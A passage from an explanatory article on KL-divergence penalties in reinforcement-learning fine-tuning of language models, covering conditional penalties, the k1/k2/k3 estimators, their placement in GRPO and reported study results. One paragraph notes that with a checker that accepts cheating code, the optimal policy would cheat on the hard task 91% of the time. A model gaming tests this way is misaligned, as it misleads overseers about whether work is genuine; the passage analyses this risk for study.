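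The penalty for a correct response is $\beta$ times the difference between its log ratio of policy to reference and the average log ratio over the correct responses in the group. If two correct responses have log ratios of 1.6 and 1.2, the average is 1.4, so the first receives a penalty of $0.2\beta$ and the second a bonus of $0.2\beta$. Wrong responses receive neither.

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on only one small model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, which they trained on competition mathematics. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher over 20 passes through the data. Models trained without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones.

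The conditional penalty assumes that the checker is right. In Example F, the checker also accepts code that cheats. The penalty would preserve the ratio of cheating to genuine solutions but would not limit how often the policy passes the tests. On the hard task, the optimal policy under this penalty would cheat 91% of the time.

### Why the same β can give different pulls

Trainers cannot compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response $y$ sampled from the policy. The common estimates are

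$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition. The average of $u$ is 1, so $k_3$ also averages to the divergence. It is never negative and usually less noisy than $k_1$, which made it popular.

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which an unbiased estimate of its value may not provide. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given response and how often that response occurs, and the correct gradient is the sum of these two effects. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second. For $k_1$, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting $k_1$ from the reward is enough.

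The yes-or-no example from the opening section shows how much this matters. The reference outputs yes half the time, the policy outputs yes 90% of the time, and the policy's only weight is its log-odds of yes. The correct gradient is 0.20, and a positive gradient moves the policy back toward the reference. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training on fresh samples.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
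|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.20 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.40 | Stable, but less accurate than $k_1$ in the reward |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty only adds noise and doesn't pull the policy toward the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $k_3$ in the reward, this policy moves away from the reference, because the $k_3$ estimate is largest for responses that the policy has made rarer, and penalizing it in the reward makes them rarer still.

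GRPO normally puts $k_3$ in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that for each token, this is equivalent to penalising KL(reference || policy). In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, that penalty leaves response A with a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.03. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues add that this penalty's pull levels off as a response becomes more common than under the reference, but can become extremely large when it becomes much rarer. They recommend putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss.

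Shah and colleagues found that, at $\beta = 0.05$, using $k_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy than using $k_3$ in the loss. The average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for a Llama model. Since a smaller $\beta$ also improved accuracy, part of the difference may come from the two methods pulling with different strengths at the same $\beta$.

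Yao and colleagues got the opposite result with $k_1$ in the reward, and all three of their models collapsed. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, whereas Shah and colleagues' algorithm only subtracts an average. Suppose four responses are all correct and have log ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their penalised rewards differ only because of the penalty, and after GRPO's normalisation they become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\beta$ is 0.001 or 1.

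Yao and colleagues therefore normalise the checker's rewards first and then subtract the penalty. Each token's penalty includes the log ratios of all later tokens, because an early token affects what the model writes next. Penalties added to the loss omit this effect. On the 2025 AIME, the corrected version raised the largest model's pass@16 to 45.2%, but the mid-sized model scored 42.2%, compared with 50.9% under the ordinary penalty.

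Even with the correct gradient, GRPO changes the strength of the pull because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a prompt with success rate $p$, right-or-wrong rewards have standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the effective strength is $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is half the nominal value at $p = 0.5$ and about a tenth at $p = 0.99$. GRPO thus weakens the pull on nearly solved prompts, where the pass@k rule of Matrenok and colleagues would make it strongest.
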